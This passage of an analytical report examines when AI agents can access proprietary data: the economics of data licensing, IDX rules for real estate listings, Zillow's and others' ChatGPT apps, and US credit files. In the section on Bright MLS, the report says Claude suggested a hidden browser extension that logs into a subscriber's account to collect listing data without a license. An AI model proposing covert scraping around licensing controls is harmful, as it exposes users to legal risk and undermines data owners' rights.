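An owner may also struggle to sell exclusivity. If an AI company pays a large sum to be the only licensee, the owner can then gain by quietly licensing a second company. The first company will offer less if it expects this. Rey and Tirole show that the problem worsens with more buyers. In a simple version of their model, with a straight-line demand curve and identical buyers, a supplier that makes secret deals earns about 89% of the monopoly profit with two buyers and 33% with ten. Keeping the input for its own subsidiary can restore the full profit. Foreclosure in this case protects a monopoly profit that the supplier could not otherwise collect, which is how Rey and Tirole reconcile the theory with the Chicago School's objection.

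Their model also implies that a rule requiring equal terms for all buyers can keep prices high. The rule stops the supplier from offering a later buyer a better deal, which can make its promise to the first buyer believable.

Developers run the opposite risk. Suppose the rival must spend $15 per household to adapt its agent to the database before the two sides agree on a fee. If it expects the owner to demand $80 afterward, it won't adapt the agent, because it would never recover the $15. Both sides would do better with a fee between $60 and $65, but the owner would have to commit to it before the rival invests.

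Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, model agents that work inside a customer's account. In their model, the user, the agent's developer and the platform invest first and bargain later. If the platform can veto the agent, the user and the developer expect to lose part of the return on their investment, so they invest too little, even if the platform never uses its veto.

### Rivals that could replace the database

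Licensing can also help a rival become independent of the owner. A home-search agent with millions of users might persuade brokers to send it their listings directly. Farrell and Weiser compare this kind of threat to Netscape's web browser in the 1990s. The browser ran on Microsoft's Windows and at first made Windows more useful, but it could have become a base for other software and made Windows easier to replace. A US court found that Microsoft saw the danger and set out to undermine Netscape.

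Now suppose that a year with the data might let the rival replace the database and leave the owner with nothing. Refusing prevents this and earns the owner $120 over two years. Licensing earns $80 in the first year and another $80 in the second only if the rival fails. Refusing is therefore more profitable if the chance of replacement is above 50%. Over five years, the threshold falls to about 31%.

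Keeping out every outside agent also makes it harder to build a competing database, because the newcomer would have to supply an agent too. But a rival that cannot get a license may buy data elsewhere. *Data Sharing with a Generative AI Competitor* (2025) models a content company that first chooses how much data to share with an AI company, which then decides how much expert data to acquire. According to Rey and Tirole, when a rival has an inferior alternative, the owner may prefer to sell the rival a limited amount rather than lose it as a customer.

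### Owners with other income to protect

Many listing services belong to associations of the brokers who contribute the listings. Hovenkamp notes in *Exclusivity Rules in Network Joint Ventures* that members of a joint venture may have different incentives from a single firm in its place. Suppose that licensing an agent would bring a listing service an extra $20 per household, but one household in 20 would then buy a home without a broker. If each lost sale cost the brokers $500 in profit, they would lose an average of $25 per household, so they would vote against the license even though the listing service itself would gain from it.

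Contributors do not always want to shut out rival AI agents. A broker selling a house benefits when more buyers see it, so brokers who mainly represent sellers may favor distributing listings widely. Listing service members whose work an AI agent would replace are the most likely to object.

Advertising creates a similar conflict within a single company. *Superplatforms are Strategically Compelled to Counteract AI Agents* (2025) argues that large platforms depend on people looking at screens where they can place ads, and that an agent fetching only the answer bypasses those ads. In the household example, if each user of the owner's own agent also brings in $30 of advertising, the owner earns $90 by refusing a license and at most $80 by granting one, so it refuses. It would do the same for any advertising income above $20 per household.

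This refusal is less clearly wasteful, because the advertising income is real and may pay for the database. But the household loses if the advertisements steer it toward worse choices than it realizes. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) suggests that agents could instead negotiate for access and make very small payments for content. In the example, such payments could change the owner's mind only if households valued the rival's agent at more than $130. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) proposes that regulators could forbid platforms to block agents from the pages people use. This would prevent refusal, but the owner would still need to replace the lost advertising income.

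### The case for refusing

Owners have legitimate reasons to keep agents out, and the most important is to recover their investment in the data. Suppose collecting and checking the records costs $55 per household. A company that expects to earn $60 or $80 per household will build the database, but one that expects to be required to supply the records for $50 will not. If the database already exists, the same requirement gives households a better agent at a lower price. A regulator who considers only existing databases will therefore underestimate the harm from forced sharing.

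Rey and Tirole see a stronger case for forcing an owner to give rivals access to an input when its control results from economies of scale or historical accident than when it results from innovation. Their examples of the first kind include a bridge, a stadium and a news agency. By this test, a listing service has a weaker claim to shut rivals out than a company that spent years writing its own legal commentary, because much of the listing service's value comes from the number of brokers who pool their listings there. But the distinction is rarely clear-cut. Listing services also pay to check records, and a legal publisher's commentary builds on public court decisions.

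Free-riding is a related concern, because a company whose agent uses checked records without sharing the cost of checking them can undercut the owner that paid for the work. A license fee solves this if the owner can set and enforce one, so free-riding is a better reason to charge for access than to refuse it.

Concerns about quality and security can justify refusing an agent at any price. A listing service may get the blame when an outside agent sends buyers to houses that have already sold. An agent's mistake in a bank account can lose the customer money, and an agent that reads messages on a social network also sees what other people wrote. Zhang and Xu find that an unconditional right to use agents leaves some of these risks unmanaged, because the developer does not bear all of the harm. They propose certification as a middle course. A platform would have to admit an agent that had the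 user's permission, kept auditable records and met security and data limits, but could refuse any other agent. In their simulations, certification reduces the losses from both extremes, though the numbers are illustrative and do not come from a real market.

### Telling exclusion from protection

The same block can keep out both dangerous agents and competitors, so an owner's stated reason is weak evidence of its motive. Its treatment of agents that pose the same risk but do not compete with it is better evidence. If a listing service licenses a mortgage company's agent but refuses a home-search agent with identical safeguards, security is a poor explanation for the refusal. The owner's agent can also be compared with the agents it blocks. If the owner is worried about stale records, it should hold its own agent to the same standard.

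A refusal is easier to defend if the rival would not pay, identify its software or accept an audit. If the rival agreed to all three and the owner still refused, the owner's accounts become important, especially its profit on its own agent, its advertising income and the fee it could have charged. A block also looks more like an attempt to shut out competition if it begins the week the owner launches its own agent than if it follows a data breach.

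None of this shows that consumers lost anything. To show that, an investigator would have to answer Krattenmaker and Salop's second question, whether the owner could raise prices or let quality fall once the rival had gone. Courts apply narrower legal tests before they order a company to deal with a rival. Studies of market entry can show what happened when other owners opened or closed their data.

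Amazon's block on Meta's Muse shows how hard it is to judge an owner's motives from public statements. Amazon cited security, but it also earns money from ads shown to shoppers on its site and has its own AI shopping tools. Meta could test Amazon's explanation by making Muse identify itself and letting an outside auditor confirm that it stores no login details. If Amazon still refused access, protecting its advertising income would become a more likely reason.

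## Which AI agents can show a buyer the homes for sale?

In the United States, an AI agent can reliably show a buyer full, current listings only if it works with a company that has a license from the local listing service. Amazon can decide by itself whether to block an agent from its store, but about 500 listing services each apply their own rules to home listings. They wrote those rules mainly for brokers' websites and mobile apps, and since October 2025 they have had to work out whether an app inside a chatbot complies with them.

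### From the broker to the portal

A homeowner hires a broker, who enters the home's address, price, photographs and description in the regional listing service. The service shares the record with its other members, called participants, who may show it to the public under the Internet Data Exchange (IDX) rules. These rules date from 2000, according to Real Estate News' *NAR policies ‘didn’t contemplate’ AI* (2025). The National Association of Realtors (NAR) writes the national policy, and its associations' listing services adopt local versions. Under NAR's *Internet Data Exchange (IDX) Policy*, a broker that refuses to let other participants display any of its listings may not display theirs.

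Zillow can use IDX because it is a broker and a participant in listing services. Realtor.com told Inman that it has no IDX feed and gets its data through direct relationships with listing services (*Realtor.com meets homebuyers wherever they are with ChatGPT integration*, 2026). Its use of a listing therefore depends on its agreements with those services.

Every IDX display must be under the participant's "actual and apparent control". A participant has actual control if it built the display, or had someone else build it under an agreement that lets the participant decide which listings appear and how. It has apparent control if a reasonable consumer would understand that the display belongs to the participant. This wording dates from 2012, and trade publications still quoted the requirement as current in late 2025.

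Suppose a brokerage hires a developer to build a chatbot and decides which listings it can show. The brokerage has actual control. But if the chatbot answers under the developer's name and never mentions the brokerage, buyers cannot tell whose display they are looking at, so the brokerage lacks apparent control.

Participants may use other brokers' listings only for IDX display and, with few exceptions, may not pass any part of the database to anyone else. However, the policy does not require them to stop recognized search engines from indexing the listings on their sites, an exception that matters for chatbots that search the web.

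### Earlier disputes over control

Victor Lund, who co-leads the real estate consulting firm WAV Group, describes several earlier disputes in *Zillow’s ChatGPT app tests the long-standing broker control principle central to IDX*. In one, Realogy and other franchise companies asked to put an IDX search on their national brand websites, and the industry refused because a franchise company is not itself a participating broker. RE/MAX got around this by passing each search on remax.com to the local RE/MAX brokerage's own site, which shows the results inside a remax.com frame.

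Brokers got permission to put listings on their Facebook pages, as long as the page clearly identified the broker. They also had to embed the listings so that Facebook couldn't read or reuse the data.

Microsoft's search engine, Bing, tried a home search that drew listings from Zillow, Realtor.com and Redfin and linked back to their sites. Brokers objected because buyers saw the first results on a Microsoft page. According to Lund, industry pressure led Microsoft to end or rework the experiment.

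These precedents suggest different answers for an app inside ChatGPT. The app resembles the Bing experiment if OpenAI receives and displays the listings, but it is closer to the Facebook arrangement if a broker displays them in a panel that OpenAI's model cannot read.

### Zillow's app in ChatGPT

Zillow (2025) announced the first real estate app in ChatGPT on October 6, 2025. According to the trade publication RISMedia, OpenAI had approached Zillow with the idea because it wanted other companies' apps to run inside ChatGPT much as they do on a phone. Logged-in US users on free and paid plans could add the app.

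The app is a connector that uses MCP. If a user asks Zillow for homes in Seattle under $800,000, ChatGPT's model interprets the request and queries Zillow's server. The server returns matching homes, which appear in the conversation in a panel that looks like Zillow's site. The panel shows photographs, maps and prices, with credit to the listing broker and the listing service. If the user then asks for a home with a finished basement, the model sends a new query. The user has to go to Zillow to book a tour, contact a real estate agent or arrange financing.

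Lund points out that this differs from an ordinary API call, in which a program requests specific data in a fixed form. The model can generate its own queries and refine them over several steps. Zillow can restrict what its server returns, but no listing service monitors the exchange as it happens.

Zillow says in its published answers to the industry's questions that it has complete control over the app and sends OpenAI no feed of listing data. OpenAI gives Zillow limited context about the user's question, without personal information. Zillow's response goes to the Zillow panel and "does not go to ChatGPT for ChatGPT to display". OpenAI keeps the user's prompts in the chat history but keeps no record of what Zillow showed in reply. It is also not allowed to train its models on the listings or reuse them elsewhere.

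Zillow had to follow local rules that vary across the country, so it adapted software that already adjusted the displays on its website and mobile apps to each region's rules. Before the launch, it showed the app to about five attorneys, who responded favorably. Together they represented 30 to 50 listing services, at most about a tenth of the country's total. Unnamed sources told Inman that Zillow had also demonstrated the app to listing services in advance.

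#### The spreadsheet test

*Zillow's ChatGPT integration forces industry reckoning* (Real Estate News, 2025) tested Zillow's account. Using a paid version of ChatGPT, reporters asked the app for homes in Orlando, Florida, priced up to $400,000, and got a map of listings. They then asked for all the data behind the map, and ChatGPT produced two downloadable files covering 100 listings. According to ChatGPT, the data included addresses, prices, lot sizes and map coordinates, and it had obtained the data by calling Zillow's tool and saving the response.

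A chatbot's description of its own workings can be wrong. But the files strongly suggest that the listings reach more than Zillow's panel, because ChatGPT could apparently read the listings and reformat them. The test does not show that OpenAI stored the listings after the conversation or trained a model on them. It also covers only the app's first weeks. Zillow declined to comment on the record.

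### Does the app break the rules?

Three days after the launch, Online Marketplaces' *Zillow Criticised for OpenAI Integration* (2025) reported that Lund wanted listing services to suspend Zillow's data feed. Lund argued that Zillow's licenses let it show listings on Zillow.com and in its mobile apps, but not on another company's site. OpenAI had no license from any listing service, so in Lund's view Zillow was republishing brokers' listings on an unlicensed site. He thought it didn't matter that ChatGPT requested the records one search at a time, because the buyer still saw them in ChatGPT. He also doubted that Zillow had apparent control, since the buyer logs in to ChatGPT and never has to visit Zillow.

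Danny Frank, a Texas real estate agent and former chair of the Houston Association of Realtors, filed a complaint with the association. He objected that brokers had not given permission to share their listings with another company's site, and that only Zillow had access to ChatGPT. He asked the association to restrict Zillow's feed until it had verified compliance.

Zillow calls the app an extension of its existing one. Michael Wurzer, chief executive of FBS, which supplies software to listing services, told RISMedia that he had reserved judgment at first, but that the app then seemed compliant. He thought it was very similar to a website or mobile app because Zillow controlled the main display. He was more concerned that AI models might summarize listings inaccurately. NAR's policy lets listing services forbid participants from modifying the information they display, so an AI summary that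 gets the number of bedrooms wrong could break a local rule even if the panel beside it is correct.

Under the policy, control depends on who decides what appears, which favors Zillow. But the policy defines electronic display as display on participants' public websites and in mobile apps that participants control, and a panel in a ChatGPT browser window is not clearly either. The spreadsheet test is important because the policy bans passing data to others. A phone can run Zillow's app without the phone's maker receiving the listings for its own use, so the comparison with a phone is convincing only if OpenAI's model also has no access to the data.

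Lund's firm, WAV Group, has a commercial interest in the outcome because it built Project NexusRE, software that controls how AI platforms use listing data. Lund wants listing services to run their own MCP servers instead of leaving that to Zillow. His reading of the rules could still be right, though he concedes that reasonable people can disagree about whether the app extends Zillow's own.

The complaint about Zillow's exclusive position soon weakened, as Redfin launched a ChatGPT app early in 2026 and Realtor.com followed on March 30. According to Real Estate News' *Realtor.com the latest portal to launch search app in ChatGPT* (2026), Realtor.com's app shows only a preview of each listing and sends serious buyers to its website for the rest. Realtor.com also prohibits the use of listing data to train the chatbot's model. Showing only previews limits how much of the brokers' material appears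 in ChatGPT, but it also gives buyers less to compare there. HousingWire reports that critics continued to argue that portals' IDX licenses do not cover other companies' sites.

### NAR leaves the decision to each listing service

NAR (2025) responded to the dispute on October 21. It welcomed the use of AI in home search, provided that it followed listing services' rules and licenses, but did not say whether Zillow's app complied. Each listing service had to assess that for itself. RISMedia's *NAR Defers on Zillow ChatGPT App, Says MLSs Can Assess, Enforce* (2025) quotes three things that NAR told them to consider:

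- whether an unauthorized party receives listing data
- whether the participant keeps control of its display
- whether the display meets local disclosure rules

WAV Group's *NAR does not see the tree or the forest* (2025) replied that none of this authorized the app. It said that a broker who believed another was misusing IDX data could also file a complaint under the Realtors' code of ethics.

NAR had reasons to avoid a national ruling. If it decided which AI products could carry the country's listings, a rejected company could accuse competing brokers of acting together to exclude it. NAR had already faced years of costly litigation, including antitrust suits over its rules for listing services. In November 2025 it approved 18 changes to its handbook for those services after its first comprehensive review of antitrust risk. One stated aim, according to Real Estate News' *Risk mitigation,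 local control drive MLS Handbook revisions* (2025), was to "promote the MLS’s independent decision-making".

Local decisions also have drawbacks. A national AI product may get a different answer in each region, and a small listing service may have little expertise in how a connector handles data. Mitch Skinner, a lawyer whose firm was examining the app on behalf of listing services, found it hard to assess under the existing policy and suggested that the services write new policies for AI. The Council of Multiple Listing Services, a trade group with 235 member services, called for rules that do not depend on a particular technology. Errol Samuelson, Zillow's chief industry development officer, wanted standardized rules and a simpler process for changing them.

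#### What the listing services decided

In October 2025, North Carolina's Canopy MLS said the app complied with its IDX rules "at this time". Stellar MLS, the largest in Florida, was consulting lawyers about whether Zillow had violated its license. Services in Georgia, Texas and Utah were still reviewing the matter. Bright MLS and California Regional MLS, two of the largest, declined to comment on the record.

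No listing service appears to have publicly ruled against Zillow's app since then. The app is still available, but that is little evidence of whether the others approve of it. Russ Cofano, a lawyer and consultant, told Real Estate News that fear of litigation would probably make everyone cautious.

Listing services can impose fines of up to $15,000, suspensions of 30 days to a year, and terminations of up to three years, according to NAR's *Summary of 2025 MLS Changes*. The fine would hardly matter to Zillow, but a suspension could remove most of a region's homes from its site. A suspension would also hurt the listing service's own members, whose sellers want buyers to see their homes on Zillow. A listing service that cuts off a portal may also have to defend itself in court, as MRED in Chicago did in *Zillow v. MRED*, a separate antitrust dispute.

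At least one listing service, GCR, was explicitly given the choice of joining Realtor.com's ChatGPT app. *Get Increased Visibility for Your Listings via Realtor.com on ChatGPT!* tells GCR's members that it opted in during the spring of 2026. It presents the listing preview in the app as an advantage, because buyers have to click through to Realtor.com to see the full listing and reach a real estate agent.

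### Bright MLS and the AI companies

Chatbots can also find listings without an app. Lund explains that ChatGPT could search Bing's index, which contained pages from portals and brokers' websites. A conventional search engine shows a short extract and a link, which may bring the broker a visitor, but a chatbot can put most of the listing in its answer, so the user may never open the page.

Against this background, Bright MLS, which has more than 100,000 subscribers, complained to AI companies about listing photographs in the fall of 2025. Its general counsel, Brian Schneider, told Williams that he had expected a fight, but the companies complied without a settlement. Art Carter, the head of California Regional MLS, has pointed out that federal damages for copying photographs start at $750 per violation, which gives a company with millions of users good reason to stop.

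Schneider divides AI companies' use of listings into three categories, though he says that they can overlap and may not cover everything:

- **Training:** courts generally allow companies to train models on the data.
- **Facts:** chatbots may generally repeat facts, such as a property's characteristics.
- **Creative content:** chatbots may not reuse photographs, descriptions, videos or floor plans without permission.

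The second and third categories follow the line the Supreme Court drew in *Feist*. The first is less settled, and Thomson Reuters's suit against Ross Intelligence is partly about it. Bright also uses contracts, which can forbid training that copyright law might allow. Kearns (2026), in *How AI Tools Are Exposing MLS Data (and Your Brokerage) to Risk*, reports that Bright requires a separate addendum to its data license before a vendor can train a model on its listings.

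Schneider also sees arguments for treating a home's status, price changes and days on the market as creative content. Many brokers want to keep these details private, because a buyer who knows a house has been for sale for six months may offer less. But these arguments look weak under *Feist*, because the number of days since a broker listed a house is a fact.

AI companies' compliance may also be uneven. In a small, informal test of three chatbots by RISMedia on May 22, 2026, Grok still supplied listing descriptions. ChatGPT and Gemini refused, citing a lack of access to the material, so the test doesn't show whether their makers had blocked it because of a complaint.

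Rajeev Sajja, Bright's chief AI officer, does not expect AI companies to follow limits voluntarily. In September 2026 he said Bright would launch its own MCP server by mid-month. The server would let subscribers connect an AI assistant to Bright's data, and Bright could measure each use instead of handing over files. This would help brokers and real estate agents who want to use AI within the rules. It would not by itself give a home buyer's own assistant access, because buyers do not subscribe to a listing service.

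Carter found that a company without a license could also get listing records through a subscriber's account. He asked Claude how to obtain California Regional's data for a hypothetical product. Claude suggested either licensing the data or installing a browser extension that would log in to a subscriber's account and collect what was needed. The listing service might never notice the extension.

### Google's route through HouseCanary

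Google, like OpenAI, has relied on a company that works with listing services. In late 2025 it began a pilot in certain markets using the listing portal of HouseCanary, a housing data firm. Catarevas (2026), in *HouseCanary CEO*, reports that the pilot led to a national agreement allowing a wider release of new listing and advertising features. Real estate agents can log in to HouseCanary's platform and pay for more exposure on Google in a chosen zip code. These are search and advertising features, not an AI agent, but the maker of an AI agent could get listings in the same way.

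HouseCanary had a national agreement with Google but not national data, so it still had to win over each region's listing service. Chris Rediger, its chief executive, said the company needed a certain market share in each area before a planned mobile feature could go live there, and that it was working hard to sign up listing services. Hundreds of brokerages, if not more, had asked when their markets would open. HouseCanary had concentrated on large brokerages because small ones have fewer resources, so it needed the listing services to supply the other brokerages' listings.

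On September 22, 2026, HouseCanary filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, a US procedure that lets a company keep operating while it reorganizes its debts. Within days, a New Jersey court allowed it to continue ordinary business and draw on new financing. Rediger said at the time that he expected no interruption for customers, hoped to finish within about 60 days and planned to pay all debts in full. The filing still exposes a weakness in Google's approach, because if an intermediary fails, Google may have to find another partner or negotiate with the listing services itself.

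### Opening a catalog in Europe

The European network that Palmquist described as open to several AI assistants appears to be Orpi, a French cooperative of 1,250 independently owned agencies. Its technology supplier, Kleio (2026), announced in June that ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI search could access Orpi's whole catalog. A user who asked one of them for a home could get live recommendations of Orpi properties without first choosing an Orpi app.

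The evidence that this already works is mixed. The same press release later says the catalog is accessible on Orpi's own platforms "today" and through outside AI search engines "tomorrow". In CX Network's *AI search for real estate*, an Orpi manager also described linking Orpi's AI agents with those of ChatGPT and Google as a goal. Orpi had clearly launched an assistant on its own website and its agencies' sites, but Palmquist's report that the outside connections were complete may have been premature.

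Elsewhere in Europe, the portal Idealista has a connector that gives Claude users access to its listings in Spain, Italy and Portugal, with photographs, descriptions and maps, according to Anthropic's *idealista*. Like Zillow, Idealista chooses to serve an assistant through software it runs.

Orpi's plan is more open, because the network wants any major assistant to recommend its homes. Orpi can do this more easily than Zillow could, since the listings come from its own agencies and it does not depend on the rules of some 500 outside databases. But the buyer would see only Orpi's homes. A US listing service pools the homes of competing brokers, which makes its data much more useful to a buyer but also gives many more people a say in who can use it.

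### Which agents get in

A developer that wants complete US listings for its own AI agent can become a licensed broker and join listing services, but it would have to apply region by region. NAR's rules also let a listing service limit IDX to participants engaged in real estate brokerage, so a software company that holds a license but does no brokerage may not qualify.

The other main route is a partnership with a company that already has the data. OpenAI got one easily, partly because it let portals reach ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users. A small developer has much less to offer. The partner also decides how much the AI agent can show and where the buyer must go next. If the partner's app returns only previews, the agent may not be able to check every suitable home for details such as a step-free entrance, even when the full listings mention them.

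An agent with neither a license nor a partner can still scrape addresses and prices from public pages, but the data will have gaps and scraping carries legal risks. In the United States, a buyer's agent has no general right to query a listing service.

An AI assistant used by a real estate agent may have access to homes that a portal's assistant does not. Under NAR's rules for 2026, a seller can ask the broker to delay public marketing while other members of the listing service still see the home. Each service sets the length of the delay. An assistant connected to the members' database could find such a home before it appears on Zillow, so a buyer might hear of it first from a human agent. A seller can also tell the broker not to share the home with other members, in which case neither assistant would find it in the shared data.

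## Which AI agents can use a person's credit file?

An AI agent can read a credit report that its user has downloaded and shared with it. A US credit bureau may also send a report directly to the agent's maker if the user asks for this in writing, but the bureau can refuse. So although a home buyer has a right to see their own credit file, they have no clear right to connect an agent of their choice to it.

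### How the bureaus build and sell the files

Lenders typically send Equifax, Experian and TransUnion monthly updates on each account's balance, credit limit and payments, because they want reports that show what an applicant owes elsewhere. A bureau uses details such as name, address and Social Security number to match the updates to people, then sells reports to lenders, insurers, landlords and others.

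A credit score is a separate product, a number usually between 300 and 850 that a formula calculates from the file. The company FICO makes the formula that most large US lenders use. The bureaus run it on their own files and pay FICO a royalty. They also own a competing formula, VantageScore, which they launched in 2006. Mortgage lenders usually buy a "tri-merge" report, which combines all three bureaus' files. Brokers said in January 2026 that it cost more than $200 (Bolivar, 2026, *Pulte targets FICO ‘monopolies’ while lenders shift to VantageScore*).

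The industry once had many credit bureaus. According to the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, they formed networks to get files from distant regions, and each network controlled its own records. In 1933 the Justice Department sued the leading trade association, and the resulting settlement was meant to limit the harm from exclusive arrangements.

A new bureau would have to persuade thousands of lenders to send it records before its reports were worth buying. Suppose it signs up lenders that hold 30% of all accounts, and a borrower has five accounts. If each account independently has a 30% chance of being in the database, the chance that all five are there is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. With 90% coverage, the chance rises to 59%, but a missing account may be the one the borrower has stopped paying. The new bureau would also lack past records of late payments, which bureaus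 can generally report for seven years. Lenders that joined would take on extra work, because federal law requires them to investigate disputes about what they report.

### Two legal routes to a report

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 is the main US law on credit files. It lets a bureau supply a report only for a "permissible purpose" listed in the Act, such as deciding on a loan, insurance or a job. An agent that processes applications for a lender can rely on the lender's purpose. An agent that only helps a buyer compare mortgages has a much weaker claim to the report, because its maker is not deciding whether to lend.

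The buyer's agent can instead rely on the consumer's written instructions, which are themselves a permissible purpose. Electronic consent can count as written. The Act does not define how specific the instructions must be, so it is unclear whether "check my credit" typed into a chat or a broad clause in an app's terms of service is enough. In December 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed requiring separate consent for a specific product, valid for at most a year, but it withdrew the proposal in May 2025. A cautious developer would still ask for consent that names the bureau, the purpose and the period.

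A consumer's written instructions allow a bureau to supply a report but do not require it to. When consumers ask for their own files, however, the bureau must disclose nearly everything in them, though not the credit score, which the Act covers separately. Each nationwide bureau must do this free once a year, and all three now offer free weekly reports online.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a credit bureau to disclose a consumer's file to the consumer on request, but it does little to explain how someone else might collect it. A consumer who inspects a file in person may bring one companion. The Act has no equivalent rule for software that makes the request, and a bureau could argue that it only has to answer the consumer. British law, by contrast, lets a person authorize someone else to request their data.

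### Proving who is asking

A bureau must require proper identification from the consumer before it discloses a file. Online, it may send a code to the consumer's phone or ask about an old loan or address. Business customers must also identify themselves and certify what they will use reports for.

An agent with access to the buyer's email and documents might pass the credit bureau's identity checks, but so might an identity thief's agent. Knowingly obtaining a credit report under false pretenses is a federal crime. That description does not fit an agent well if it fills in a form with its user's approval, but there is no settled rule for how the bureau should distinguish such an agent from an impostor. For now, the safest method is for the buyer to log in, download the report and give the agent the file.

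### Errors and disputes

Credit bureaus must follow reasonable procedures to assure the "maximum possible accuracy" of their reports. *Court grants preliminary approval of $100M FCRA class settlement* (Orrick, 2026) reports that a coding error allegedly changed scores that a bureau sent out between March 17 and April 8, 2022. *Atlanta's Equifax to pay $100M after miscalculating credit scores* (Manins, 2026) identifies the bureau as Equifax and reports that the settlement covers around 4 million people. The $100 million comes to about $25 each before legal fees. An agent using those scores would have misjudged some buyers' loan options even if its reasoning was sound.

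If a consumer disputes an entry, the bureau generally has 30 days to reinvestigate. Lawsuits often concern how thorough the reinvestigation must be. Orrick's *District court allows consumer credit reporting lawsuit to proceed* (2026) describes a case in which a woman said her report showed a growing debt even after her card issuer had credited the late fees and interest back to her. The court refused the three bureaus' request to dismiss the case.

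An agent could quickly compare three reports and find such errors, but it should not necessarily send the dispute itself. A bureau must reinvestigate when the consumer notifies it directly or through a company that resells reports. In *Warner v. Experian* (2019), the Ninth Circuit held that letters from a credit repair company did not trigger this duty, because the consumer had played no part in preparing or sending them. A letter that the agent drafts and the consumer reviews and sends is more likely to trigger it. Courts have not settled how much the consumer must do when software handles the rest.

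### Could the agent's maker become a regulated company?

The Act regulates more than the three large bureaus. It applies to any "consumer reporting agency", which broadly means a company that:

- regularly assembles or evaluates information about consumers
- does so for fees, dues or on a cooperative nonprofit basis
- does so in order to supply reports to third parties, who use them for decisions such as whether to lend

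An agent that explains a credit report only to the person it describes does not meet the third condition. But an agent could also combine the buyer's credit report with bank records, conclude that the buyer can afford $3,270 a month, and send that finding to six lenders. If its maker does this regularly for a fee and the lenders rely on the finding, the maker starts to resemble a credit bureau. It would then need procedures for ensuring accuracy, handling disputes and checking each lender's purpose.

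An AI agent's developer could argue that it is not a consumer reporting agency because it only supplies a tool. In *Zabriskie v. Fannie Mae* (2019), homeowners argued that Fannie Mae, which buys mortgages from lenders, was a consumer reporting agency because its underwriting software evaluated borrowers' credit data. The Ninth Circuit disagreed, partly because it reasoned that the lenders, not Fannie Mae, used the software to evaluate borrowers. That reasoning helps a developer whose software runs under the user's control more than one whose own servers collect the records, select the relevant ones and write the summary. Courts have not settled which description fits an AI agent.

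### Limits that come from contracts

A company with a permissible purpose still needs a contract with the bureau. These contracts commonly limit a report to one customer's decision, restrict resale and forbid using the data to build a competing product. Congress has overridden a few terms. A bureau cannot stop a lender from showing a rejected applicant the report that led to the rejection, and a contract cannot stop a mortgage lender from telling an applicant their score.

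Some terms of FICO's contracts with the bureaus became public through *In re FICO Antitrust Litigation Related Cases*, a suit in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois. One clause barred the bureaus from developing or distributing scores too similar to FICO's, for example by matching the same number to the same risk of default. Another let FICO replace its royalty schedule once a year. The plaintiffs say FICO used this clause in 2015 to charge lenders seven times the usual rate for scores used in prequalification, an early estimate of whether someone will get a loan, if they bought a competitor's score as well. FICO denies that this was a penalty and says the royalty applied whenever a lender disclosed any score online during prequalification. Either way, the clause could make it more expensive to run an agent that shows buyers their scores while they shop for loans.

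To tell privacy limits from commercial ones, it helps to ask whether the consumer can lift the restriction.

| Limit | Can the consumer lift it? | Whom it mainly protects |
|---|---|---|
| Permissible purpose | Yes, with written instructions | The consumer |
| Identity check | No, but the consumer can pass it | The consumer |
| Restriction on resale | Usually not | Both: it keeps files from spreading and preserves the bureau's sales |
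| Ban on building a competing score | No | The bureau or FICO |
| Extra royalty for displaying a score | No | FICO |
| Experian's barrier between a UK user's score and ChatGPT's model | No, though the user can type the score in | Both: it keeps the score private and keeps users dependent on Experian's panel |

### How assistants get credit data now

Large AI companies mostly rely on firms that already have contracts with the bureaus, or on a bureau itself, as with ChatGPT's US link to Experian. Experian also has its own AI assistant, EVA, for its members. A bureau's assistant needs no outside license for that bureau's file, but the bureau has a commercial interest in what the assistant recommends.

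The best-known deal with an intermediary is between OpenAI and Intuit, which owns Credit Karma, an app that shows people their credit reports and suggests loans and cards. In November 2025 Intuit agreed to put its apps in ChatGPT and to spend more than $100 million on OpenAI's models over several years, according to Bloomberg Government's *Intuit to Spend Over $100 Million on OpenAI Models in New Deal* (2025). Insightful Accountant's *Intuit’s Financial Intelligence Apps Now Live in ChatGPT* reports that the apps are now live for logged-in US users on the Free, Plus and Pro plans. The published payment is from Intuit to OpenAI for the use of models, so it does not show what access to the credit data is worth.

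Intuit says the Credit Karma app in ChatGPT explains a user's credit health and finds cards and loans they are more likely to get. Any resulting action takes place within Credit Karma. Sasan Goodarzi, Intuit's chief executive, said customers who use the app will be within Intuit's "four walls", according to Customer Experience Dive. Zillow has a similar arrangement with ChatGPT.

The buyer has reason to treat the app's suggestions with some care, because Credit Karma earns money when members take up lenders' offers. In 2022 the Federal Trade Commission accused it of telling people they were "pre-approved" for offers when, for many of those offers, lenders turned down almost a third of applicants. Credit Karma paid $3 million to settle. The app has also long shown scores from only two bureaus, Equifax and TransUnion, calculated with an older version of VantageScore than mortgage lenders now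 use. An agent that relies on the app may therefore miss an error in the buyer's Experian file.

### FICO's prices and the VantageScore alternative

Bill Pulte, who heads the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), says that FICO has raised the price of a score by 1,800% since 2020. If so, a score that now costs $10 at FICO's wholesale mortgage price would have cost about 53 cents in 2020. FICO's revenue from scores was $458.9 million in the quarter that ended in June 2026, up 41% from a year earlier, and FICO attributed most of the increase to a higher price for mortgage scores.

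Lenders and other buyers of scores have been suing FICO since April 2020. They say it has kept about 90% of the market for scores sold to businesses through its contract clauses, a lawsuit against VantageScore and a publicity campaign. In November 2024, Judge Edmond Chang let the monopolization claims against FICO proceed to the evidence-gathering stage but dismissed all claims against the credit bureaus. The plaintiffs had argued that the bureaus accepted FICO's restrictions in return for a promise that none of them would pay more than another. Chang found this implausible, partly because the bureaus had invested heavily in VantageScore and FICO had sued them. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois does not appear to have ruled since then on whether FICO broke the law. In its filing for June 2026, FICO reported no material exposure from its legal proceedings.

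Regulators have changed the market faster than the courts. FHFA oversees Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, so its rules determine which scores many mortgage lenders can use. FHFA (2022) approved VantageScore 4.0 and a newer FICO model, FICO 10T, but lenders had to wait years to use either. A pilot of VantageScore with 50 lenders began in May 2026, and on September 4 FHFA opened it to all lenders that sell to the two companies. Since October 1, both companies have used one table of fees for VantageScore and the older Classic FICO. Previously, lenders had to subtract 20 points from a VantageScore before looking up the fee.

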